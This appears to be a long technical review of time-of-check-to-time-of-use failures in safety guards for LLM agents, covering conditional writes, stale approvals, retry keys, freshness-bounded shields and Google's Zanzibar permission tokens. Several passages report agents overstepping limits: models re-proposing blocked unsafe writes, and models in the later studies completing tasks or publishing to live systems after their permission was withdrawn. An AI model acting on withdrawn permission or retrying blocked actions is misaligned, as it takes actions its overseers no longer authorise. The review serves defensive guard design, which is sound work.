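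### Results on PostgreSQL

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards under the worst timing by having a second program change the data exactly between the check and the write. They ran each method on 3,520 decisions. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 of them and was harmless in another 1,600, and nothing changed in the other 320.

Writing directly, without a guard, was unsafe in 45.5% of all decisions. These were all the decisions where the change was dangerous. The table separates the results for dangerous and harmless changes.

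| Method | Unsafe writes, dangerous changes | Blocked actions, harmless changes | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Read again, then write | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

Four-fifths of the harmless changes in this test altered the row that the agent had read, and the version guard blocked all of those and none of the others. The 80% therefore doesn't estimate how often the guard would block work unnecessarily at a real company. The condition guard's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote both the guard and the program used to judge it for the same set of tasks.

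Zheng and colleagues also ran a test with random timing, which is more informative about ordinary use. In one setting, sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second, most of them dangerous, and agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. Direct writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts. Reading again just before the write, without combining the two into a single step, reduced unsafe writes to at most 0.2% in every setting tested.

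Re-reading the state therefore removes most of the danger if the write follows immediately. But SafePred takes several seconds per decision, and a guard that slow would leave plenty of time for another change if it read the state before evaluating the action.

In the same busy setting, the version guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. At 70%, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard. The any-change guard did badly even when little was happening, partly because the test's own setup changed its counter.

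Locking the row for the final check and write also prevented unsafe writes, but only by changing the order of events. If an update recording a failed validation arrives while the row is locked, it has to wait until the agent has promoted the snapshot. The method scores well because the promotion was valid when it happened, but the company is now using a bad snapshot, and no check at the moment of writing can prevent harm from an update that takes effect afterward.

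### Who holds the version number

A version guard needs an expected version, which the language model can include in the proposed call, as a client does with If-Match. Alternatively, the runtime (the ordinary software that runs the agent's tools) can note the version whenever it delivers a record.

Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small models and replayed each one against every guard. When the model supplied the number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when the runtime held it.

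The unsafe writes occurred because models sometimes wrote the wrong version number. If a model sees version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation then moves the row to 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the promotion. All of the 4.9% came from one of the three models, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and its own rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%. In a later collection, Llama-3.2-3B reached 31.7%, while two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, stayed at or below 1.1%.

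The runtime already has the number and can attach it to the write, so there is little reason to rely on the model to copy it, though a leading model would probably do so correctly almost every time.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard blocks fewer legitimate actions because it ignores changes that its author considered irrelevant. If the author forgot something, it ignores that as well. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover:

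| Hazard | Condition guard | Version guard | Any-change guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a role after the approval for it expired | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Promoting a snapshot after somebody promoted a newer one | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Replacing a password or key while another replacement is under way | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deleting a file that another job has just started to use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
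| Adding workers after the quota has run out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All five got past the condition guard in every trial. The version guard stopped three of them because each changed the row that the agent had read, which was enough to trigger the guard regardless of why the change mattered. The other two got past every guard because the new reference and the exhausted quota were recorded in other tables. Even the any-change guard's counter didn't cover those tables.

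This is a reason to use both tests. If the version is unchanged and all the relevant facts are in that row, the write can go ahead. If the version has changed, the guard can test the conditions. For an irreversible action, it could also require that every changed field be on a list of harmless fields. An update to an audit field would then not block the write, but a change to a field that the guard's author had never considered would.

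An incorrect condition can be as serious as a missing one. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, the guard allowed every action in the races where permission had been withdrawn. It also allowed all of them when they kept the condition but tested it against an outdated copy of the policy. Lyu and colleagues found that ATR's error rate closely matched the share of missing links. When they randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and an action in 1%, 5% and 10% of cases, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions.

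### Facts in another table

The obvious repair for the file-deletion hazard is to add the missing fact to the condition, so that the database deletes the file only if no row in the references table points to it. In database terms, this adds a subquery, a question about another table inside the same instruction. Zheng and colleagues found that it worked when the new reference was already in place before the deletion began, but failed in all 100 trials where the two overlapped:

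1. A program locks the file's row and adds a reference to the file, but has not yet committed the change, so other programs can't see it.
2. The deletion starts. The database gives it a view of the data as it was at that moment, without the new reference, and makes it wait for the lock.
3. The first program commits and releases the lock.
4. The deletion continues with its old view, finds no reference and deletes the file.

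Putting the check inside the instruction didn't help, because the instruction used a snapshot of the references from before the other program committed. The version that worked in all 100 trials first acquired the lock on the file's row, then started a new instruction to look for references. By then the other program had committed, so the new reference was visible. When there were no references, the median deletion took 2.31 milliseconds, compared with 2.10 for the original guard.

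This repair works only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. A program that skips it can still add a reference just after the deletion has checked for them.

Shared limits need similar coordination. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each try to transfer one credit from different accounts. Neither transfer changes the other's account, so version checks on the accounts pass, but together the transfers bring spending to 11. The paper's system, MasuGate, locks the team's budget while it checks the policy and makes the transfer.

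In a test where 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50, MasuGate allowed exactly 50. A setup that read the total first and passed it to a separate policy program allowed about 81. MasuGate also locks only one budget at a time, so other teams can continue. When each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86 per second, while a single lock over everything completed 53.

### When another service grants permission

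A lock in one database can't prevent changes to facts in another. Zheng and colleagues modelled this by checking permission with a separate authorisation service, then making a conditional write that left out the permission condition. When somebody withdrew permission between the two steps, the write still went through. This made 9.1% of all decisions unsafe, or one in five of those where the change was dangerous. With random timing the rate was at most 0.5%, though a permission service that answers from delayed copies would lengthen the time in which a withdrawal could be missed.

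Checking the record's version more carefully doesn't detect a revoked approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, had agents prepare a change to a support ticket, then revoked the approval without changing the ticket. The If-Match check passed every time because the ticket was still at version 7.

A write should go through only if both the record and the permission for the write are unchanged. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a refund policy stored apart from the order. After the policy limit changed, a check on the order's version alone let through all 100 attempts. When the same transaction also checked the policy's version, it rejected all 100. The attempts all repeated one scripted sequence, so they establish the mechanism but not how often the problem occurs.

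That solution requires a database that can test both versions at once. If the permission belongs to a separate company or service, the guard needs something the service performing the write can verify, such as a permit for that one action. The permit in Santos-Grueiro's system expires and works only once, and the service uses it up in the same step as the write.

### What the agent does after a block

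After a block, the agent may try again, look for another way or stop. Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of the block affects that choice, using 1,839 blocks where repeating the action could never be safe. The table gives the share of cases where each model tried the action again anyway.

| What the agent received | Gemma4-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
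| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 43.3% | 96.5% | 21.8% | 26.9% | 48.2% |
| The same reason, with the current record | 9.8% | 86.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current record | 6.0% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

For three of the models, most of the improvement came from receiving the current record. The record alone had little effect on Llama, which changed its behaviour only when told in the message that a condition had failed. Naming the failed condition helped slightly more, but the gain of 3.6 percentage points was below the five points that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

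These figures matter more for a version guard than for a condition guard. If the agent rereads the snapshot, the runtime records version 18. If the agent then overlooks the failed validation and proposes the promotion again, a version guard allows it because the version is still 18. The condition guard would block every attempt. The version guard's perfect safety score covers only the first attempt, and after that its safety depends on the agent understanding what it has read.

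The models in the table are small, and stronger ones seem to handle refusals better. Santos-Grueiro ran 20 tasks in which the ticket's owner changed something before an approved write, using Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After the guard refused the write, the models read the ticket again in all 20 cases. They then made 19 authorised writes, and no unauthorised writes got through.

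In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models lost permission to publish to a live system without being notified. None of them checked whether they still had permission before trying to publish. When a permission check blocked them, they published to a test system instead in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. Without the check, they published to the live system without permission in all 12 runs, so they still needed the block even though they responded well to it.

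### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

A conditional write can also make it safer to retry after a timeout. Suppose the agent sends a refund that applies only if the ledger is at version 7, and the reply gets lost. If the agent resends the request unchanged, at most one of the two can succeed, because the first to be applied moves the ledger to version 8. This works even if the original request is still on its way, which is the case where the guard failed in Li's experiments. But a refused retry doesn't show whether the agent's own refund or a clerk's changed the version, so the agent still has to look for its refund in the ledger.

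An idempotency key protects against duplicates without a version number, provided that the service remembers the keys it has received. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine such keys with a procedure called verify-before-retry:

1. Send the request with a key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, accept it.
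3. If the outcome is unclear, wait and check whether the intended result exists.
4. If it does, report success. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again.
5. If the result is definitely absent, send the request again with the same key.

The check in step 3 has to cover the whole result. For example, an invoice may exist but lack its amount because the service failed halfway through.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulator, running a Gemini Flash-Lite agent 25 times per setting. When faults were most frequent, an agent that simply retried caused duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on another. Verify-before-retry reduced both figures to 20%. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked the result but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full procedure. It also completed more tasks, though with so few runs the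 difference could be due to chance.

A service that recognised every key would have prevented the remaining duplicates, so the simulated tools probably ignored some keys or received repeated calls with new keys. If a service doesn't accept keys, preventing duplicates depends entirely on step 5, where an effect that isn't visible yet can look definitely absent. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't prevent errors when the check reads outdated information.

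ShiftGuard calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time slot. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of 30 in the same slot, both could get the same key and the service would drop the second. If the agent itself repeats a call in the next slot, the repeat gets a new key and the customer may be paid twice. Basing the key on the specific return being refunded would avoid both problems.

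A key also can't detect that somebody else has already completed the action, such as a clerk who refunds the order by telephone without using the agent's key. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar flaw by making their guard look for a marker left by earlier attempts instead of checking for the effect. The guard then repeated actions that another program had completed without leaving the marker. A refund guard therefore needs both a key to recognise the agent's own repeats and a condition, such as "no refund exists for this return", to detect refunds issued by others.

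### Actions that can't be guarded this way

All of these methods need a service that can test a condition and act in one step, and many of an agent's tools don't offer that.

Email is the clearest case because the mail server has no record of whether the recipient's contract is still valid, so it can't make sending depend on that. The guard can check the contract immediately before sending, which leaves a short gap between the check and the send, or hold the message in an outbox for a few minutes in case something changes. Once the recipient has read the message, nobody can undo that. If the mail service supports idempotency keys, the guard can at least use one to prevent a second copy.

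The HTTP standard requires servers to evaluate If-Match, but Strauss pointed out in a discussion among the standard's developers that a server which creates no ETag for a record may ignore the header. The service would then carry out the agent's conditional write unconditionally. Some organisations prevent this. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, which sets rules for programmers in the Welsh health service, requires servers to reject a change that arrives without a condition. Before relying on an unfamiliar service, a developer can send a harmless update with a deliberately wrong ETag and see whether the service refuses it.

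Shell commands are harder still, because one command can change thousands of files and there is no single version number for all of them. A few commands have useful conditions built in. For example, the backslash in the Gemini CLI case works as a small conditional write, because it stops Windows from moving files into a folder that doesn't exist. But nothing similar exists for a script that installs software, edits settings and restarts a server.

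When a service can't tie an action to the facts that justify it, Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking the action if it is irreversible or if the facts concern safety or authority. That rule is sensible for deleting a production database, but it would stop much of the agent's ordinary work if it applied to every email that depends on somebody else's records. For routine messages, a fresh check just before sending is probably the better compromise.

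## Approvals that expire before the action is carried out

Many environments keep changing while a guard checks an action, and the guard can't lock them. Zheng and colleagues put the check inside the database write, but a radio network or a web page offers no way to do this. An approval that was correct when the guard gave it can therefore be wrong by the time the action takes effect.

The delay depends largely on the guard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control simulated robots, measured practically no delay for a guard that only matches rules, but 22.81 seconds per episode for one that had a language model reason about every movement. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that a guard for tool calls took 1.57 seconds per call, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needed for its own step, so the observation behind the call is more than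 five seconds old when the guard finishes.

### Correct when checked, wrong when used

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies this problem in self-adaptive systems, which are programs that monitor something and keep adjusting its settings. In this study, approvals go wrong only because the system keeps running while the guard decides, with no attacker involved.

One of their five simulators, DeltaIoT, models a network of radio sensors. An action is acceptable there if packet loss, the share of messages that never arrive, is at most 0.10. The replay test works as follows:

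1. Take an action that the controller proposed at step *t* of a recorded run.
2. Let a fixed program, the reference checker, judge whether the action is acceptable in the state at step *t*.
3. Go forward *K* steps in the recording, keep the action the same, and let the checker judge it again.
4. Compare the two verdicts.

*K* is the delay in steps, counted from the observation rather than the verdict and rounded up to a whole number. If the system acts every 0.25 seconds, a 2-second delay is eight steps. The later states come from a run in which the controller kept acting, so they may differ from the states in which a delayed action would have taken effect.

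Shraga and colleagues report three measures, each based on a different set of actions:

| Measure | Actions included | What counts | Result at eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict change | All proposed actions | The checker's verdict changes in either direction | 5.3% to 48.4% across five simulators |
| Approval expiry | Actions that passed and were acceptable when checked | The action is no longer acceptable | 3.4% to 24.7% across five simulators, without protection |
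| Invalidity at use | Everything a language-model judge approved | The action is unacceptable, whatever the reason | 11.5% to 36.8% for four judges on DeltaIoT |

Approval expiry covers only approvals that were correct when given but became wrong before the action was carried out. Verdict change also includes actions that became acceptable during the delay, where the loss is a missed opportunity. Invalidity at use also includes actions that the judge should never have approved.

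The effect of a longer delay varied by simulator. In mRUBiS, a simulated marketplace that repairs itself, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, it was already about 48% after one step and barely changed after that. If the share of acceptable actions stays constant, two unrelated verdicts disagree at most half the time. A verdict in these two simulators was therefore a poor guide to whether an action was still acceptable one step later, and cutting the delay from eight steps to two would hardly have helped.

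### The freshness-bounded shield

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval a lifetime that depends on how close the system is to its limit and how fast it is moving. Let θ be the limit, *z* the current reading and *m* = θ − *z* the distance between them. If the reading moves by at most *b* per step, it moves by at most *Kb* in *K* steps and can't cross the limit as long as *Kb* ≤ *m*. The approval therefore remains valid for *m*/*b* steps.

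Nobody knows *b* for a live system, so the freshness-bounded shield replaces it with *v*, a running average of recent movement:

*v*ₜ = 0.1 × |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁| + 0.9 × *v*ₜ₋₁

lifetime = *m*ₜ / *v*ₜ, rounded down to whole steps.

The full rule also caps the lifetime and sets a minimum for *v*, which keeps the lifetime finite when the reading happens to be still. The shield refuses the action if the reading is at or past the limit, or if the approval is older than its lifetime. The system then uses a fallback, such as handing over to a safe backup controller.

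Suppose the limit on packet loss is 0.10 and the reading is 0.06, a distance of 0.04. If the reading has been changing by 0.01 per step, an approval has a lifetime of four steps, so the shield rejects one that is eight steps old. If the reading has been changing by only 0.004 per step, the lifetime is ten steps and the shield accepts the same approval.

The next table gives the share of correct approvals that had expired after eight steps.

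| Simulator | What it models | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Radio network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | Resource management in cloud computing | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | Self-repairing marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Choice between image-recognition models | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | Assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A guard that refused everything would also have no expired approvals, so these figures need a measure of how well the system still worked. Shraga and colleagues give one only for DeltaIoT, where the average reward was −960 with and without the shield. A version of the shield that used only the distance to the limit also had no expired approvals, but the reward fell to −1050. The reward was −965 with a version that used only recent movement, but 23.9% of approvals expired.

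The test also included a fixed deadline, which gave a reward of −1200. Every approval was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline could only accept them all or refuse them all, and the low reward suggests that it refused them. The shield's much better reward is therefore some evidence that it was selective, but the two methods may have used different fallbacks, and the test covered only one delay in one simulator.

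### Why a sudden jump defeats the shield

In the earlier example, the approval has a lifetime of ten steps. If a machine near the sensors starts to cause interference and packet loss jumps from 0.06 to 0.11 in the next step, the approval becomes wrong, but the shield would keep using it for nine more steps. This can happen because the lifetime is based on the average of past changes in packet loss, which doesn't limit how large the next change can be.

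The average also responds slowly after the shield measures a jump. New movement has a weight of only one tenth, so a jump of 0.05 raises an average of 0.004 to 0.0086.

This matters for agent guards because many of the facts they need change only in jumps. A customer's refund total can stay at 60 for weeks and then suddenly rise by 25. A manager's approval is either in force or withdrawn, with no distance to measure between the two. The shield works much better for readings that drift, such as load or temperature, than for most business records.

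Nobody has yet tested the shield together with a language-model judge. In the main experiment, Shraga and colleagues used the reference checker's verdicts as the approvals, so every approval was correct at the start and any later failure had to come from the passage of time. A judge's mistaken approvals would have made it harder to tell which failures came from delay, as they do in the figures of 11.5% to 36.8%. The shield might catch some of those mistakes, since it refuses an action when the reading is already past the limit, but it doesn't otherwise reconsider the judge's decision.

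### When is another look worth its cost?

For facts that change abruptly, a guard can estimate how often they change. The following rule uses invented numbers for illustration, and nobody has tested it on a working guard.

Suppose changes that would invalidate an approval arrive independently at an average rate *r*. Divide the gap *t* between the observation and the action into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance of none in the whole gap is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance of at least one change is therefore

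1 − exp(−*rt*).

Let *L* be the loss from acting on an invalid approval, *c* the cost of looking again, and *u* the short gap that remains between the new reading and the action. Looking again lowers the expected loss from *L*(1 − exp(−*rt*)) to *L*(1 − exp(−*ru*)), so the guard should re-read when

*L*(exp(−*ru*) − exp(−*rt*)) > *c*.

Suppose that in the shop, a change that would make a refund wrong arrives once every 50 hours on average, so *r* is 0.02 per hour. A wrong refund costs 30 units, a fresh look at the ledger costs 0.01, and the refund follows two seconds after the look. If the approval is 30 minutes old, the chance of a change is about 1% and the expected loss is 0.30 units. Looking removes almost all of that loss, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the approval is 30 seconds old, looking saves only about 0.005 units, less than it costs. The break-even age is about one minute. If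 the action could instead destroy a database worth 100,000 units, the break-even age would be barely more than two seconds. Even a fresh reading is two seconds old when the action follows, so the guard should look again before practically every such action.

The example assumes that changes happen at a constant rate and don't reverse, that the new reading is accurate, and that the guard blocks the refund if it finds a change. The rate is the hardest part to get right. It can vary over the day, since a shop's clerks are busier at noon than at midnight, and if changes are rare, the guard has few past cases from which to estimate it.

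The guard can also hold the action. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, describe a system that decides when an agent should recheck its stored facts. If *q* is the chance that a fact is out of date and *g* is what the agent loses by not using a fact that still holds, they value a check that settles the matter at

min(*qL*, (1 − *q*)*g*).

When *q* is low, the guard would allow the refund without checking, so a check helps only by catching a change. The guard would hold the refund when *q* is high, and a check then helps only by preventing a needless refusal. If needlessly withholding a proper refund costs the shop 5 units, the expected benefits in the two cases are equal when *q* is 1/7. The approval in the example reaches that point after 7.7 hours, which is when a check is most valuable. A guard that can't check should allow the refund before then and hold it afterwards.

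Their formula for *q* also allows for facts that change back. If a fact changes at rate λ and reverts at rate μ, the chance that it is out of date after time *t* is

λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + μ)*t*)).

With equal rates, this formula never gives a value above one half. It suits a network that becomes congested and recovers, while the simpler formula suits a refund that a clerk won't reverse.

Wu and colleagues tested ERRAND on a small language model in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. Without rechecking, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a stored fact when the fact still held, and on 6.3% when it had changed. Each check used a step that could have gone to the task. With no limit on checks, ERRAND used 11.0% of the agent's steps for them. A policy that rechecked eagerly used 70.7%, yet its success rate was 4.5 percentage points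 lower than ERRAND's with a limited number of checks. ERRAND also learned from ordinary work, because using a fact usually reveals whether it still holds. A guard can learn in the same way from the results of the calls it allows.

When several pending actions share a limited number of checks, checking now can leave too few for later. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents with standing instructions, such as releasing an order once an inspection has passed. On one benchmark, a simple learned rule for choosing useful checks preserved at least 99.9% of the quality with 42% to 54% fewer checks. Planning for later checks helped when the limit was too low to meet demand.

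### When a second look takes too long

Reading a ledger takes milliseconds, but asking a language model to reconsider the action can take seconds, and the environment may change again in that time. Chen and Wang (2026) measured this in *One Step, Four Clocks* with an agent that had to click a moving balloon or type a code before it changed. They compared keeping the original action, restarting the model with a new screenshot, and having an ordinary program update only the click position or the code to type. The table shows successes in 100 trials.

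| Change while the model was thinking | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click was still close enough to always hit it, but restarting the model made every attempt miss because the balloon moved away during the second round of thinking. Restarting worked only when the screen stayed still afterward. It added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second.

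A guard with a slow model could therefore have the model judge the action once, then use fast code to recheck the few facts the approval depends on. This works only if somebody has identified those facts. Chen and Wang wrote their updates separately for each task. An update also can't help when the action itself is no longer right. In one of their tasks, a trading signal reversed from buy to sell, which required a new decision.

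Another option is to monitor the screen while the main model reasons. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small model that interrupts the agent's reasoning when a new dialog appears and cancels a pending click if its target has gone. This raised success on a set of changing web pages from 39.5% to 44.2% but made little difference on ordinary desktop tasks. The small model checks whether an action still makes sense on the screen, so a guard would need different checks to detect that a policy no longer permits the action.

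### TOCTOU-Bench and its defences

Security researchers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first dedicated study of it in language-model agents, according to Rashidi's 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. Lilienthal and Hong's benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, appeared in August 2025 and has 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, one tool call reads something that a later call relies on being unchanged.

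Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting** changes the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring** uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which a language model prepares in advance. The monitor stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's plans.
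- **Tool fusing** combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't stop to think between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. Both figures are surprisingly low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable, probably because the automatic monitor did the counting and it misses most vulnerable sequences. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the defences made agents safer. The shorter gap from tool fusing is more convincing, but fusing also removes the model's chance to consider what the first call returned, so the fused tool's code has to decide whether the second call should go ahead.

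*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later moved the check closer to the action. Its system records changes to a web page while a browser agent plans, then examines that record just before the agent clicks. If a change might matter, the system cancels the click and alerts the user. This cut the time in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The system prevented the error in all 14 test cases, whereas a warning in the agent's prompt made no measurable difference. However, it can interrupt the agent unnecessarily, for example when an advertisement refreshes.

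Santos-Grueiro found the same problem with permissions in products people were using. Of 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed, five involved an approval that stayed in effect after a change. In one, the product still accepted a user's approval to run a script after the script's contents had changed.

That study also tested whether agents notice such changes for themselves. In 36 runs per model, a condition of the agent's permission changed partway through the task. With no signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid permission in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When the service notified them of the change, this happened in one run for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Sonnet. When the models instead had a tool for looking up the current status, it happened in 2 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 for Sonnet. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in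 34 runs, but Sonnet used it in only 12. A designer therefore can't rely on the agent to decide when to check. Notices don't always arrive in time either, and a small Qwen model often sent the write before any notice could reach it.

The expiring permits in Santos-Grueiro's system can remain usable after permission is withdrawn, but only for a limited time. A permit can be no older than its lifetime plus twice the largest clock error when a service accepts it. With a 30-second lifetime and clocks each accurate to half a second, the limit is 31 seconds. If the owner withdraws permission one second after the permit is issued, the agent could still use it for up to 30 more seconds, unless the service can also cancel permits.

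## Permission checks on delayed copies: Google's Zanzibar

An expiry time limits an approval's age regardless of what has changed since. Zanzibar, the service that checks permissions for Google products such as Drive, Photos and YouTube, sets a limit based on the content it protects (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019). It can answer from an old copy of the permissions, as long as that copy is at least as recent as the latest change to the content.

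### Two trillion permissions

Zanzibar stores each permission as a short statement, such as "Bob is a viewer of this document". The viewer can also be a group, which can contain other groups, and a document can inherit the viewers of its folder. A single check may therefore have to follow a long chain of statements.

At the time of the paper, the service held more than 2 trillion of these statements and handled over 10 million requests per second. In one week of December 2018, checks peaked at about 4.2 million per second and writes at about 25,000. Google kept complete copies in more than 30 locations so most checks could use a nearby one. Those checks took about 3 milliseconds at the median and 11 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, even at the busiest point of the week. But changes take time to reach every copy, so a nearby copy could be several seconds out of date.

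### The new enemy problem

If a permission check uses a list of viewers that is even a few seconds out of date, someone can see content they were never meant to see. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem and give two examples. In one, Alice removes Bob from a document's list of viewers and then asks Charlie to add something to the document. If the check uses a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can see what Charlie added.

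| Time | Event | Bob on the current list? | Bob on the nearby copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59:59 | The nearby copy receives its latest update | Yes | Yes |
| 10:00:00 | Alice removes Bob | No | Yes |
| 10:00:04 | Charlie saves the new content | No | Yes |
| 10:00:06 | Bob opens the document | No | Yes, so he sees the new content |

In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. The documents inherit the folder's viewers. If a permission check accounts for Charlie's move but not Bob's earlier removal, Bob can see documents added after he lost access.

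### How a zookie prevents it

Zanzibar first has to keep changes in their real order. It stores permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives every write a timestamp. If one write leads to another, even through a telephone call that no computer records, the earlier write gets the earlier timestamp. Spanner does this by tracking how far off its clocks might be and waiting out that uncertainty before it confirms a write. Each permission check uses a snapshot, which contains every write up to a certain time and none after it.

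Snapshots are enough to protect the folder. In a snapshot from before Charlie's move, the new documents aren't connected to the folder, so Bob gets no access through it. A snapshot from after the move also includes Alice's removal of Bob, so he gets no access then either.

They aren't enough for the document, because its text is in a separate system and Zanzibar could check Bob against a snapshot from before his removal. Zanzibar handles this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a timestamp:

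1. When Charlie is about to save, the document application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar always uses the newest data for this kind of check.
2. If Charlie may edit, Zanzibar returns a zookie with the time of that data, here 10:00:04. Alice's removal has an earlier timestamp.
3. The application stores the zookie and the new text together in one indivisible write.
4. When Bob opens the document, the application sends the zookie with its request.
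5. Zanzibar must use a snapshot from 10:00:04 or later. The nearby copy is too old, so Zanzibar gets fresher data, finds that Bob isn't on the list and refuses.

The zookie sets only a minimum timestamp, so Zanzibar can use any snapshot at least that recent. Once the nearby copy is current to 10:00:04, later checks on this version of the document no longer need distant data. In the week that Pang and colleagues measured, checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones.

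However, if an application doesn't send a zookie, Zanzibar uses a reasonably recent snapshot, and Bob might still get in.

### The stale answers that remain

The zookie ensures that the snapshot is at least as recent as the last change to the content. If Bob was removed before that change, the snapshot includes his removal. If he was removed after it, the snapshot may miss the removal, but the content dates from a time when Bob could still open it.

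AuthZed's *Consistency is the Key to Performance and Safety* (2024) argues that this remaining case is harmless because the user had access to the same content a few seconds earlier. AuthZed develops SpiceDB, an open-source system that follows Zanzibar's design. The argument works well for someone rereading a page. But Bob may have had access to a thousand files and opened only ten, and a program acting for him could copy many of the others before the old list disappears.

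Agents make this worse because they work quickly. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) notes that the number of requests an agent can make after losing permission is its speed multiplied by the length of the window. With a five-second window, an agent that makes 100 requests per second could open 500 files. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of requests instead of the time. In a simulation, an agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests when its permission expired after a fixed time, but 50 when it had to renew its permission after every 50 requests. This limit holds at any speed, although the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic and 50 requests could still expose 50 confidential files.

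An outdated permission is more dangerous when someone wants to change or delete something. If Bob loses the right to delete a file and deletes it two seconds later, his recent permission doesn't make the deletion less harmful. AuthZed therefore recommends checking such actions against the latest data, as Zanzibar does before every edit.

Even Zanzibar's check before an edit leaves a small gap, because the application doesn't have to save the content in the same transaction. If Alice removes Charlie between the check and the save, his edit still goes through. If she removes Bob during that gap, the new content gets a zookie that predates his removal, so he may briefly be able to see it. Closing the gap would require a conditional write that also covers the permission, as in the ShiftGuard tests.

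### Choices in current systems

SpiceDB lets an application choose the freshness of each check. By default it uses a recent snapshot that can miss new changes, and AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* gives the usual window for this as five seconds. For a stricter check, the application can send a ZedToken, SpiceDB's equivalent of a zookie. It can also ask for full consistency, which bypasses the cache and is much slower. According to AuthZed's *Consistency*, even a fully consistent check ignores anything written after the request starts.

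SpiceDB can run on several databases, and some of them don't order writes the way Spanner does. On CockroachDB, AuthZed makes related writes overlap by having each one also write to a shared key. A company that copies Zanzibar's tokens without this ordering may not get the same protection.

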